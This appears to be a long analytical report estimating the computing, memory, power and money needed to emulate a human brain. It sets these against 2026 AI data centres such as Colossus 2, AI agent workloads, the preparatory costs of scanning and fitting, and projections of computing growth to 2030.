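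A better comparison is between the computing power GPT-3 needs to run and the power needed to match the brain's abilities. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for the brain, given the right software, and considers 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. At one token a second, roughly the pace of a person writing, GPT-3 needs 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, about 30 to 300,000 times less than that range. But this pace is arbitrary, because GPT-3 can write much faster than a person and read a long passage in one go, and there is no agreed number of tokens that equals a second of human thought. Carlsmith's figures also assume that the computer has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy, which has not yet been achieved in brain simulations.

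Training can reasonably be compared with the years a person spends learning. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain that performed the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s would perform 10^24 operations, or about three GPT-3 runs. The two are close at this estimate, but Carlsmith's plausible range runs from a thirtieth of a GPT-3 run to 300 runs. At 10^15 FLOP/s, Astra's training equals the first thirty years of about a thousand people, so any match that existed in 2020 had disappeared within six years. It is also unclear when a brain's training begins, because evolution shaped the brain before birth, and counting evolution would add many orders of magnitude.

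Comparing parameters with synapses causes a different confusion, as happened in the same forum discussion. One commenter cited a post that equated GPT-3 with 175 bees by treating each of its 175 billion parameters as a synapse. A comment on that post had put a human at 140,000 bees, or 800 GPT-3s. Someone else then divided the roadmap's 10^18 FLOP/s for a spiking brain by 10^15 for GPT-3, got 1,000, and observed that the two ratios nearly agreed. The agreement means very little, because the bee calculation compares numbers of connections, while the other divides a brain's operations per second by GPT-3's operations per block of text.

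The bee post's author warned against taking the comparison too seriously, since a synapse is not exactly one 16-bit parameter. GPT-3 uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token. In the detailed brain scenario, a clock-driven synapse takes eight operations at each of 10,000 steps a second and stores four numbers instead of one. Memory can be compared directly, in bytes. GPT-3's parameters take up 350 GB at 16 bits each, which fits on five H100s, while the synapses in the detailed scenario take up 2.7 PB, nearly 8,000 times as much.

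There is still a serious argument that the closeness is not a coincidence. One reply to the original question argued that AI systems should start to show human-like abilities when their computing approaches the brain's, and that estimates based on the brain had been a fairly good guide to progress in machine learning. The argument concerns task-matching, so the high figures for emulation don't affect it. But the plausible range for the brain is so wide that the argument would have seemed confirmed if AI had reached human-like abilities at almost any point in the past decade.

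Recent models also show that ability can vary a good deal among models trained with the same amount of computing. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it did not do markedly better in assessments than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked other companies' improvements in training methods. If better methods can make up for several times less computing, then knowing that a model matches a person's abilities is little help in estimating how much computing the person's brain does.

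## How a simulated brain compares with the data centres of 2026

In theory, a real-time, event-driven simulation of the whole human brain would use a few percent of the capacity of the largest AI data centre of 2026. A clock-driven version of the same model would need about eight data centres of that size, because it reads every synapse at every step.

The largest site by electrical power is in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs chips for the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the capacity of its computing hardware at about 1,037 megawatts (MW) in November 2026. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, follows with 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI often infers a site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images.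 It expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three could be wrong.

Colossus 2, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), leads data centres in computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that it has 1.11 million H100-equivalents and cost $35.8 billion. The company's first Colossus held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI.

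Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) gives a similar total of 17.1 million. Buyers added roughly 13 million in 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, the total sold would pass 50 million by the end of 2026.

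### What one site could run

H100-equivalents are a poor unit for a brain simulation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the unit compares chips by their peak rate of 8-bit matrix operations, which a spiking network can hardly use. The site's chips are a better guide. A SpaceX filing, which Epoch AI uses for its estimate, describes 110,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GB200 processors and at least 330,000 Blackwell GB300s. NVIDIA rates each at about 80 TFLOP/s of general 32-bit arithmetic and 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Each GB200 processor has 186 GB of memory, and each GB300 has 288 GB.

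| Property | Colossus 2 | Number of H100s with the same total |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit matrix operations | 2.2 × 10^21 a second | 1.11 million |
| General 32-bit arithmetic | 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 530,000 |
| Memory capacity | 115 PB | 1.4 million |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.5 EB/s | 1.05 million |

Colossus 2 has only about half the general arithmetic capacity that its headline figure implies, because chips have improved little at general arithmetic since the H100. But it has more memory than implied, which suits a brain simulation well.

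The next table shows the share of Colossus 2 needed to simulate a human brain in real time. The largest share in each row is how much of the site the simulation would occupy.

| Brain model | Arithmetic | Memory capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| Detailed scenario, event-driven, 1 spike/s | 1% | 2% | 1–7% |
| Detailed scenario, event-driven, 4 spikes/s | 1% | 2% | 4–16% |
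| Detailed scenario, clock-driven | 40% | 2% | 8 sites |
| Roadmap level 5, corrected | 28 sites | 14% | 8–80 sites |
| Roadmap level 6 | 280,000 sites | 35 sites | 2,300–23,000 sites |

The population row assumes one 32-bit number for each of the roadmap's 10^13 parts, and the level-6 row assumes one for each chemical in each compartment. The bandwidth ranges depend on how scattered the memory accesses are and how many time steps the program can compute each time it loads data.

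A clock-driven simulation would need less than half of one site's arithmetic capacity, but a large share of the whole industry's memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that all AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes a second. The simulation would need 27 million, or 39% of the total, rising to 58% if it also writes the changing synapse variables back after each update. The event-driven version would need less than 0.5% at one spike per neuron per second.

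More detailed neurons cannot be simulated at close to real time. Level 5, with its 10,000 compartments per neuron, would fit easily in the memory of Colossus 2 but would run at least 28 times slower than real time. The mouse cortex simulation that was actually run on Fugaku supports a similar conclusion. Its rate of operations, scaled up by neuron count, would require the peak arithmetic of 11 sites like Colossus 2 for a human cortex and 62 for a whole brain.

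All these arithmetic shares assume that the chips run at full speed, but the largest brain simulations have achieved only 1 to 2% of peak. At that efficiency, an event-driven brain simulation would need 45 to 90% of the general arithmetic in Colossus 2. Blackwell chips have about twice as much bandwidth per arithmetic operation as an H100, so they might spend less time waiting for data, but nobody has published a large brain simulation on them. Good software might reduce the requirement to a few percent of the site, but existing results support an estimate of most of it.

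If good software arrives, many data centres smaller than the record holders could simulate a brain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of about 78,000 H100s, or 7% of that of Colossus 2. An event-driven simulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, although the comparison is inexact because Huawei's Ascend chips have a different balance of arithmetic, memory and bandwidth.

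### Is a human emulation within reach of the first Colossus?

Zanichelli and colleagues think the first Colossus, at its original size of 100,000 H100s, could supply the computing for a human brain emulation. Whether it could depends on which arithmetic units the simulation can use. The chips' matrix units peak at seven times the 14 EFLOP/s (1 EFLOP/s is 10^18 FLOP/s) that the clock-driven detailed scenario needs. But a spiking simulation mostly has to use the chips' general units, which peak at only 6.7 EFLOP/s, so even with perfect software it would take more than two seconds to simulate each second of brain time.

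Memory bandwidth would slow the simulation much further. The 100,000 chips can read 335 petabytes a second, but the clock-driven program would need to read 27,000 petabytes a second to keep up with real time, so it would run at least 81 times slower. A simulated day would take nearly twelve weeks. If connection delays allowed the program to compute ten steps each time it loaded data from memory, the same day would take a little over a week.

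Event-driven simulation makes the claim much more plausible. It needs less than 5% of the first Colossus's general arithmetic capacity, about a third of its 8 PB of memory and, at one spike a second, no more than about three-quarters of its bandwidth. Colossus would also have enough memory to simulate learning, which requires the memory of 68,000 H100s. It could not simulate highly detailed dendrites in real time. With 230 compartments per neuron, the event-driven program needs as much arithmetic as the clock-driven one does with five, so it would run at half speed at best. If the software reached only 1 to 2% of peak performance, even the five-compartment brain would run two to five times slower than real time.

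So the claim holds for a machine that can store a moderately detailed human brain and run it at a useful speed, provided programmers write much more efficient software than they have so far. It does not hold for a clock-driven simulation in real time.

Money and competition for chips are also practical obstacles. The first Colossus has since grown to about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic has agreed to rent all of it. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for this site and part of Colossus 2.

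### The price of an hour

The event-driven simulation would need roughly 20,000 H100s. At $2 an hour each, they would cost $40,000 an hour, or $350 million for a year of continuous running. The hourly cost would be $20,000 with 10,000 chips and $80,000 with 40,000.

Rental prices vary almost as much as the chip count. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists rates from $1.49 an hour on the marketplace Vast.ai to $6.98 on Microsoft's Azure. Renting 20,000 chips would therefore cost about $30,000 to $140,000 an hour. Amazon's prepaid blocks of capacity, at $5.97 per chip per hour, would cost nearly $120,000 an hour. The low end is probably unrealistic, because the simulation needs thousands of chips on one fast network and the cheapest offers are usually for a few chips at a time.

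These prices also no longer fall steadily as the chips age. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rental prices rose 40% in 2026, as demand for AI coding tools caused a rush for GPUs. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Anyone who wanted 20,000 chips to simulate a brain would be bidding against companies that have paying customers for the computing power.

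Newer chips would not make the simulation much cheaper, since it mostly needs memory. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives median prices for November 2026 of $1.60 an hour per chip for a group from 2020 to 2023 that includes the H100, and $5.45 for a group released since. At these prices, the 34,000 H100s that can hold uncompressed synapses would cost $54,000 an hour, and the roughly 9,400 GB300s with the same total memory would cost $51,000. The comparison is rough because each group mixes several models, and a GB300 may well rent for more than its group's median. The GB300s would also have about a third less total bandwidth than the H100s.

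Buying the hardware would cost more upfront. Colossus 2 cost about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings and cooling. At that rate, 20,000 of them would cost $640 million. Enough of the site to hold the uncompressed synapses would cost about $840 million.

These prices all apply to a program that uses the chips efficiently. At 1 to 2% of peak performance, the simulation would need 235,000 to 470,000 H100s and cost roughly $500,000 to $900,000 an hour.

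### Compared with a worker

If a skilled professional costs an employer $200 an hour, a simulated brain that did the same work at the same speed would cost 200 times as much, or $40,000 an hour.

Running the simulation faster would not close the gap. At five times real time, it needs 75,000 to 180,000 H100s, so each hour of simulated thought would cost $30,000 to $72,000. An employer with an urgent problem might pay for the speed, but would get little or no discount on each hour of thought.

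The gap may be wider than the hourly rate implies. A faithful emulation would presumably need sleep, and an hour of sleep takes about as much computing to simulate as an hour awake. Eight hours of sleep for every sixteen awake would raise the price to $60,000 per waking hour, even if the operator paused the program whenever it had no work to do. The estimate also leaves out the simulated body or other source of sensory input that the emulation would need.

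To match the professional's wage, the whole machine would have to rent for $200 an hour, or one cent an hour for each H100. That is 1/200 of the $2 hourly price of an H100.

### Compared with AI models on the same chips

This hardware can do much more work running AI models than simulating a brain. GPT-3 fits on five H100s, so 20,000 H100s could hold 4,000 copies. They could hold 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a much larger model that needs 8 to 16 chips, and each copy can serve many users at once.

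A benchmark called AA-AgentPerf, made by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, gives a more direct comparison. It replays recorded sessions of coding agents (AI programs that write and run software over many steps) to measure how many agents the hardware can run at once without falling below a set speed. Forkast reports that NVIDIA's GB300 system ran 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second each, about 20 times as many as the H200. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the megawatts cover only the accelerators and their memory, so a figure for a whole data centre would be lower.

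That implies about 4,600 agents per megawatt on H200s. Twenty thousand H200s draw up to 14 MW and could run about 64,000 agents. The same number of H100s would run fewer because they have less memory. A coding agent cannot replace a person in every respect, and the number of agents depends on the model they use. But even if one person's work took a hundred agents, the H200s would do the work of 640 people, compared with one person if they ran a brain simulation.

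The comparison has become less favourable to brains with each generation of chips. Between the H200 and the GB300, the number of agents per megawatt rose twentyfold, partly because chip designers have focused on low-precision matrix arithmetic. Memory per chip only doubled, and each GB300 draws more power, so the number of brains per megawatt rose less than twofold.

Prices for finished work differ even more. A 2,000-word memo is about 3,000 tokens, which cost 3 to 9 cents to generate with a language model at $10 to $30 per million tokens. If the simulated professional needed three hours to write it, the computing would cost $120,000, more than a million times as much. This ratio overstates the difference if the person's memo would be better or would draw on knowledge that only this person has. An emulation might be worth its price to someone who needed that particular person's judgement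 and could not ask them, but probably not for ordinary office work.

These comparisons apply to emulation. A program that matched the brain's abilities at Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s would need about one H100 with its matrix units at full speed, and would cost a few dollars an hour to run.

### Compared with research and industry budgets

Simulating one brain would be a small expense for the AI industry. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach a trillion dollars a year in 2026, nearly 1% of world output. At that rate, the industry spends $350 million, the cost of simulating a brain for a year, in about three hours. OpenAI alone plans to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, and a year of simulation would cost 0.7% of that.

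Large AI companies also have enough chips already. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI puts Google DeepMind between 1 million and 2.5 million. Setting aside 20,000 would take up 1 or 2% of either company's capacity. The main drawback would be giving up the customer work and training runs that need those chips.

At this price, a neuroscience laboratory with a $1 million grant could run the simulation for only 25 hours. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so running one simulation for a year would cost $700,000 for each of them. A ten-minute run would cost about $7,000, plus loading time, and a laboratory could learn a good deal from ten minutes of spikes. It would have far more trouble paying for months of simulated learning, or for the thousands of runs that researchers use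 to adjust a model's parameters.

If all 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 had done nothing else, they could have supported only about 800 emulated brains, and one percent of them could have supported eight.

### Compared with 20 watts

An AI data centre typically draws about twice the combined power rating of its chips, according to Epoch AI, because its servers, networks and cooling also use power. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so each one accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts, or perhaps 1.2 at an efficient site. A simulation on 20,000 H100s would therefore draw 24 to 28 megawatts. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the simulation would use 1.2 to 1.4 million times as much power for the same second of brain activity.

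Newer chips help only a little. Colossus 2's computing hardware has a power capacity of about 2.2 kilowatts per Blackwell processor. At that rate, the 9,400 GB300s that could hold the synapses would need about 20 megawatts, excluding most of the power for cooling.

Twenty-eight megawatts would still be a minor load for a modern AI site, at about 3% of the capacity of Colossus 2. But the clock-driven simulation's 8.1 million H100s would draw about 11 gigawatts, roughly nine times as much as the New Carlisle campus, including the campus's cooling.

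At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 28 megawatts of electricity costs about $2,200 an hour, or 6% of the $40,000 rent. Most of the rent pays for chips, servers and buildings. Even if electricity were free, the simulated professional would cost nearly 190 times as much as the real one.

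## Computing needed before a simulation can run

The estimate of $40,000 an hour for a simulated brain assumes that the model already exists. To build it, researchers would have to image a real brain and trace its wiring, fit the values that images do not show, and work out how synapses change with experience. Some of this could take more computing than running the finished simulation for a year.

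### Imaging and tracing

To follow the thinnest fibres and find the synapses, researchers need images made of cubes 10 to 20 nanometres wide, called voxels. A brain of 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres contains 1 to 1.4 × 10^21 voxels 10 nanometres wide. Zanichelli and colleagues allow two bytes for each, which gives 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (1 ZB is 10^21 bytes). One byte per voxel, enough for 256 shades of grey, would halve the total, so estimates from one to three zettabytes can describe the same images. Imaging a cubic millimetre of human cortex this finely produced 1.4 petabytes of data, which scales up by volume to 1.6 ZB for a whole brain and supports this range.

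The uncompressed images of one brain would fill at least an eighth of the world's digital storage in 2025, which was roughly 16 zettabytes. Existing methods can compress such images 128-fold without harming the tracing, which leaves 16 to 22 exabytes. At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte a month, storing 20 exabytes would cost $4.8 billion a year. Buying the storage hardware might cost $200 million to $1 billion. The finished model takes up 2.7 petabytes in the detailed scenario, about a millionth of the raw images, but researchers could not safely delete the images after building it, because nobody knows yet which details matter and the brain itself would be gone.

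Neural networks can trace the neurons by sliding small filters over the images. One layer with 32 input channels, 32 output channels and filters three voxels wide takes about 55,000 operations per voxel. Ten such layers would take 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP for a whole brain, somewhat more than training Grok 4 took. This work suits a chip's matrix units. If it ran at 40% of their peak speed on H100s rented at $2 per hour, it would cost about $930 million.

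That figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Using 20-nanometre voxels would cut it to an eighth, as would using a network that does most of its computation on a lower-resolution copy of the image. Flood-filling networks need more computation because they trace one neuron at a time and process the same voxels repeatedly. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to report the FLOP they use per cubic micrometre, because published methods are hard to compare without it.

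So far, correcting the networks' mistakes has cost far more than running them. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and another $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading, or $100 to $300 per neuron. A 2025 preprint reports that an AI system called PATHFINDER makes proofreaders 84 times as productive on high-quality images. If that holds for a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost about as much as imaging. Even at that reduced cost per neuron, proofreading a human brain would cost $100 billion to $300 billion, so automation has to improve much further before computing becomes the main cost of tracing.

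Microscope speed limits brain scanning more than computing does. A fast electron microscope with 91 beams can sustain about 200 million voxels a second, so one machine would take 190,000 years to image a human brain. If enough microscopes worked in parallel to finish in a year, they would produce about 600 terabits of data a second, or 5 terabits after compression. The network inside a Google data centre can carry 13,000 terabits a second.

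### Fitting the model to recordings

A wiring map does not show exactly how strongly each synapse acts or how easily each neuron fires. Modellers have to choose these values so that the model behaves like a real brain, usually by running it, comparing the result with recordings, and adjusting. The computing this takes is roughly:

FLOP for fitting = number of runs × seconds of brain time per run × FLOP/s of the model × cost of working out each adjustment

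No general estimate is possible, because the number of runs can be anything from a handful to millions, depending mostly on how many values the modeller leaves free. Shiu's model of the fruit fly brain has more than 50 million synapses but only one free value, which scales the strength of all of them. Shiu and colleagues set it so that when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. The model then got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right.

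Fitting many values at once requires a better method than trial and error. Genetic algorithms run many candidate models, keep the best and combine them, which works for single neurons with a few dozen unknowns. For a whole brain, the program would have to calculate how the error changes with all the values at once, as AI developers do when they train a language model. That takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model alone. If fitting the event-driven detailed scenario took 10,000 passes over ten minutes of recorded activity, it would need 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, equal to 18 GPT-3 training runs. On a machine that runs the model in real time, this would take about 200 days and cost $200 million. A million passes would take 57 years, unless many machines shared the work.

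This method also needs a great deal of memory, because the program works backwards through the run and needs the model's earlier states. The neurons' variables alone take up 6.9 terabytes per step, or 69 petabytes for each second of brain time, which is more than half the memory of Colossus 2. The program could instead save only every hundredth step and recompute the others when it reaches them. This cuts the memory to about 1.4 petabytes but adds as much arithmetic as another plain run.

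More computing does not help if the recordings contain too little information to determine synapse strengths. An average neuron has about 2,000 incoming synapses. At one spike a second, it fires 600 times in ten minutes, which is very little evidence for inferring 2,000 strengths. Even ten-minute recordings of this kind do not exist for people. The best probes record about 100 human neurons at once, during brain surgery.

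### Working out how synapses learn

To add long-term plasticity to the detailed scenario, modellers need a rule for how each type of synapse changes after a given pattern of activity. They cannot observe these changes across a living brain, because imaging a whole brain finely enough to see its synapses destroys it. One alternative is to simulate the individual molecules in the spine beneath a single synapse and derive the rule from the results.

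Bartol and colleagues simulated part of this process in 2025. Their program, MCell4, moves molecules at random through a realistic model of a spine and lets them react when they meet. The simulation followed about 1,000 molecules in one chain of reactions, centred on an enzyme that helps to strengthen synapses. Simulating ten seconds in the spine took roughly 2,400 hours of work by one processor core.

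Lasting changes develop over minutes to hours, so a complete simulated measurement would have to run 100 to 1,000 times longer. Including the other reactions involved might multiply the work by another 10 to 100, for a total of 2.4 million to 240 million core-hours. If one GPU could replace about 240 cores, that would be 10,000 to a million GPU-hours, or $20,000 to $2 million per measurement. Programmers have not yet adapted this kind of software to GPUs, and on ordinary processors each measurement would cost 10 to 100 times more.

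Each measurement would take about 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP. Even this is probably too high, because it assumes each GPU runs at about 280 TFLOP/s. That is four times an H100's rate for general-purpose arithmetic, and simulating randomly moving molecules makes little use of the chip's faster matrix units. Between 10,000 and a million measurements would need 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP in total and cost from $200 million to $2 trillion. The low end is a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The high end would take about seven years on all 16 million H100-equivalents that were running at the end of 2025.

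Laboratory experiments are much cheaper per measurement. A technician or robot grows neurons from stem cells, stimulates them, preserves them chemically and measures their molecules under a microscope. In bulk, each measurement might cost $30 to $100, so a million would cost about $100 million including equipment. The main delay is the one to three months the neurons take to mature, which faster computers cannot shorten.

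A simulation yields more information because it records every molecule throughout the run, whereas an experiment captures a single moment and kills the cell. If that makes one simulation worth 10 to 100 experiments, ten thousand simulations, costing $200 million to $20 billion, could replace at most a million experiments, costing $100 million. Experiments would still be cheaper, though better algorithms could change this. A program that tracked concentrations where molecules mix evenly, and individual molecules only where they don't, might need far less arithmetic.

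The number of measurements is the least certain part of either budget. A million might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own rule regardless of its surroundings. If the rules depend on combinations of cell types and chemical signals, researchers might need 100 million, which would cost $5 billion to $10 billion even in the laboratory.

### The worm that fits on any computer

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to better brain emulations is a shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. Their strongest evidence is the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, after some 15 years of tracing by hand. A home computer is powerful enough to simulate the worm, but nobody has built a faithful emulation of the whole animal.

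OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can reproduce a worm's basic crawling. Its contributors had direct electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels and took values for the rest from other species. The more advanced BAAIWorm, published in 2024, simulates 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than 2 micrometres long, together with a body that moves through fluid and sends signals back to the brain. The simulated worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does. But the team could check only five of its neuron models against electrical recordings. They assigned values to the others by grouping similar neurons, and tuned the synapses until the network's activity looked realistic.

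The wiring diagram lacks some of the information a simulation needs. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and no simulation includes them. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, partly because of chemicals released outside synapses. The original diagram is also a composite of several animals, and later studies found that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age.

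Recordings of the worm's neurons are just as incomplete. One of the best data sets covers about 150 neurons in the head, sampled 1.7 times a second for 16 minutes per animal. Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained neural networks to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 steps, or less than 20 seconds. The researchers estimated from how accuracy improved with more data that reaching 180 steps would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

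Too few people may have worked on simulating the worm. No single laboratory has all the necessary skills, and a well-funded institute might have succeeded by now. But it would have spent most of its money on recordings and experiments, so this explanation also suggests a lack of data. A more serious objection is that the worm shows only that ample computing is not enough, while memory and the links between chips still limit simulations of a human brain.

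### Can cheap computing replace measurement?

If computing became cheap enough, researchers might calculate some of what they now have to measure. This has already worked in the fruit fly. Lappalainen and colleagues built a model from the wiring of part of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion in film clips, without fitting it to recordings of neurons. All neurons of the same type shared the same settings, which kept the number of unknowns small. After training, the model's motion-detecting cells responded much as the real ones do.

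Although computing replaced recordings in these cases, it could not replace the wiring map. In the same experiment, the model did much worse when the researchers removed the correct wiring or the information about which synapses excite and which inhibit. Earlier fly models, which covered about 15% of the neurons and guessed connections from how close the cells were to each other, had little success in predicting what particular neurons do.

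Machine learning can also reduce the number of measurements needed. In mouse tissue, Tavakoli and colleagues stained certain synaptic proteins and trained a network to predict their locations from the shapes in the image alone. Its predictions were accurate on new images, so researchers could map a large volume with fewer rounds of staining. They would still need stained samples to train the network, and probably new ones for each brain region where synapses look different.

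Molecular simulation also relies on measurement. Bartol and colleagues' model of a single chain of reactions has about 140 parameters, such as how fast molecules spread and how readily they bind. Researchers must measure these values or calculate them from still finer simulations. Molecular simulation therefore moves this work from whole neurons to individual molecules, which may be easier to study.

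The argument is weakest for a particular person's brain, because no amount of computing can recover that person's wiring without a scan. The Allen Institute points out that even with a scan, scientists would have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and molecules, and it expects human emulation to take a few more decades.

### One-off costs and costs for every brain

Researchers would mostly pay only once to work out the learning rules. People differ far more in their wiring than in the chemistry of their synapses, so most of the results could be reused. A $10 billion programme spread over 100 brains would add $100 million to the cost of each. Some of the work might have to be repeated for people whose genes produce unusual versions of the relevant proteins. To repeat it, researchers could rerun a simulation with the altered protein, but a laboratory would need to grow new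 neurons. Tracing software and the typical settings for each cell type are also largely one-off costs.

Every new brain would need its own imaging, storage, tracing and proofreading. Automated tracing alone, at $930 million, would use as much chip time as running the finished simulation for more than two and a half years. Some of the fitting would also have to be repeated, because two people's neurons of the same type may behave differently. If the aim is a generic human brain, one scan might be enough. Running a second copy of an existing emulation would take about 20,000 more H100s but none of this preparatory work.

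## How large computing systems may be by 2030

By 2030 the largest AI data centre may have about ten times the computing capacity of the largest in mid-2026, Colossus 2. With efficient software, a site that size could run more than a hundred event-driven simulations of a human brain in real time, each with five compartments per neuron. Much of this growth would come from companies buying more chips and building larger sites.

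### The trend so far

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on 500 machines from 2019 to 2025. They searched the web for announcements, added entries from existing lists and checked each machine by hand. They included a machine only if it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer when it began operating. They then fitted growth rates to the 57 machines that ranked in the world's top ten when they began operating.

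Performance in 16-bit arithmetic grew 2.5-fold a year. About half of this growth came from adding chips and half from faster chips, with the number of chips and the speed of each chip both growing 1.6-fold a year. Power demand grew 2.0-fold a year and hardware cost 1.9-fold. If these trends continue, the leading machine of June 2030 will have 2 million chips, perform 2 × 10^22 operations a second, need 9 gigawatts (GW) of power and have hardware costing $200 billion. Pilz and colleagues think companies could find the chips and the money, but expect power to be the main obstacle, because 9 GW is the output of nine nuclear reactors.

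That projection was too low for its first year. It put the leading machine of June 2026 at 500,000 H100-equivalents, but Colossus 2 reached 1.11 million in July, about a year ahead of the trend.

Four more years at the same rates would multiply performance by 39 and power by 16. Applying those factors to Colossus 2 as of mid-2026 gives a site with 43 million H100-equivalents and about 15 GW of computing hardware in mid-2030.

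Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, but this rests on only ten data points. When its researchers varied the data to allow for errors, the rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, which would multiply capacity by between 28 and nearly 680 over four years. Because this range is so wide, construction plans and supplies of power and memory are a better guide to 2030 than the growth trend.

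### Sites, power and money

Announced sites roughly follow the 2.5-fold trend until early 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, when the trend would give 4.4 million. It knows of no planned site that would put growth above its own faster trend before then.

Planned power falls further behind a trend of doubling every year. Epoch AI expects the largest site by planned power, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, to have 2.26 GW of computing hardware by mid-2028. Doubling every year from Colossus 2 would require 3.8 GW by then. A 15 GW site would need about as much power as the hardware in all 99 data centres that Epoch AI tracks, which totals 15.7 GW.

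A 15 GW site could still open by 2030, although none has been announced. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites can go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a site opening in 2030 might not break ground until 2028. But a developer would have to secure the power, and Pilz and colleagues expect trouble with permits, electrical equipment and local opposition. Modern Power Systems reports a more modest forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, that training a leading model could require more than 4 GW by 2030.

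Companies can also spread their chips over several sites. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one campus. This would work well for many simulated brains, since separate brains do not exchange spikes. Splitting one brain between distant sites would be harder. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so in a real-time simulation a spike with a 10-millisecond delay could reach a site up to 2,000 kilometres away. Connections between neighbouring neurons have delays too short for that, so the split would have to follow the brain's long-range nerve fibres.

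Money may limit the size of these systems before power does. If costs keep growing 1.9-fold a year, a 2030 successor to Colossus 2 would cost about $470 billion, nearly half of what the whole AI industry is spending in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that investments of hundreds of billions of dollars could pay off if AI automates a substantial part of the economy. But Epoch AI also calculates that once the leading AI companies use most of the world's chips, the industry's spending would have to more than double each year for those companies' computing to keep growing fourfold a year. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

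### The memory shortage

Memory supply is especially important for brain simulations, which often need more chips for memory than for arithmetic. SK Hynix, one of the world's main memory makers, said in October 2026 that the current shortage would last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

Fourteen large customers have signed contracts for more than half of SK Hynix's memory capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to Clubic's *Mauvaise nouvelle*. The company regards nearly all its output as reserved until 2029, counting deals still under negotiation. New factories will not ease the shortage soon. One $13 billion plant should start only in 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026).

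Memory makers have an interest in predicting strong demand, as TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* (2026) points out. SK Hynix's operating margin was close to 80% in the third quarter of 2026, which gives every producer a reason to expand. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) discusses the risk of overcapacity later. A glut would make brain simulations cheaper, but it is more likely after 2030 than before because factories take years to build.

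So far, memory has kept pace with arithmetic. Colossus 2 has about 104 GB per H100-equivalent, compared with 80 GB on an H100. But if matrix performance per chip keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, a chip in 2030 would need about 1.7 TB to maintain that ratio, six times as much as a GB300 has. Given the shortage, it is safer to assume half that ratio, or about 50 GB per H100-equivalent and just over 800 GB per chip.

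General arithmetic will probably also grow more slowly than headline capacity. Pilz and colleagues cite growth of only 1.28-fold a year in 32-bit performance per chip. At that rate, each H100-equivalent would supply about 13 TFLOP/s of general arithmetic in 2030, down from 32 at Colossus 2. A site with 39 times Colossus 2's headline capacity would therefore have only about 16 times its general arithmetic and 19 times its memory.

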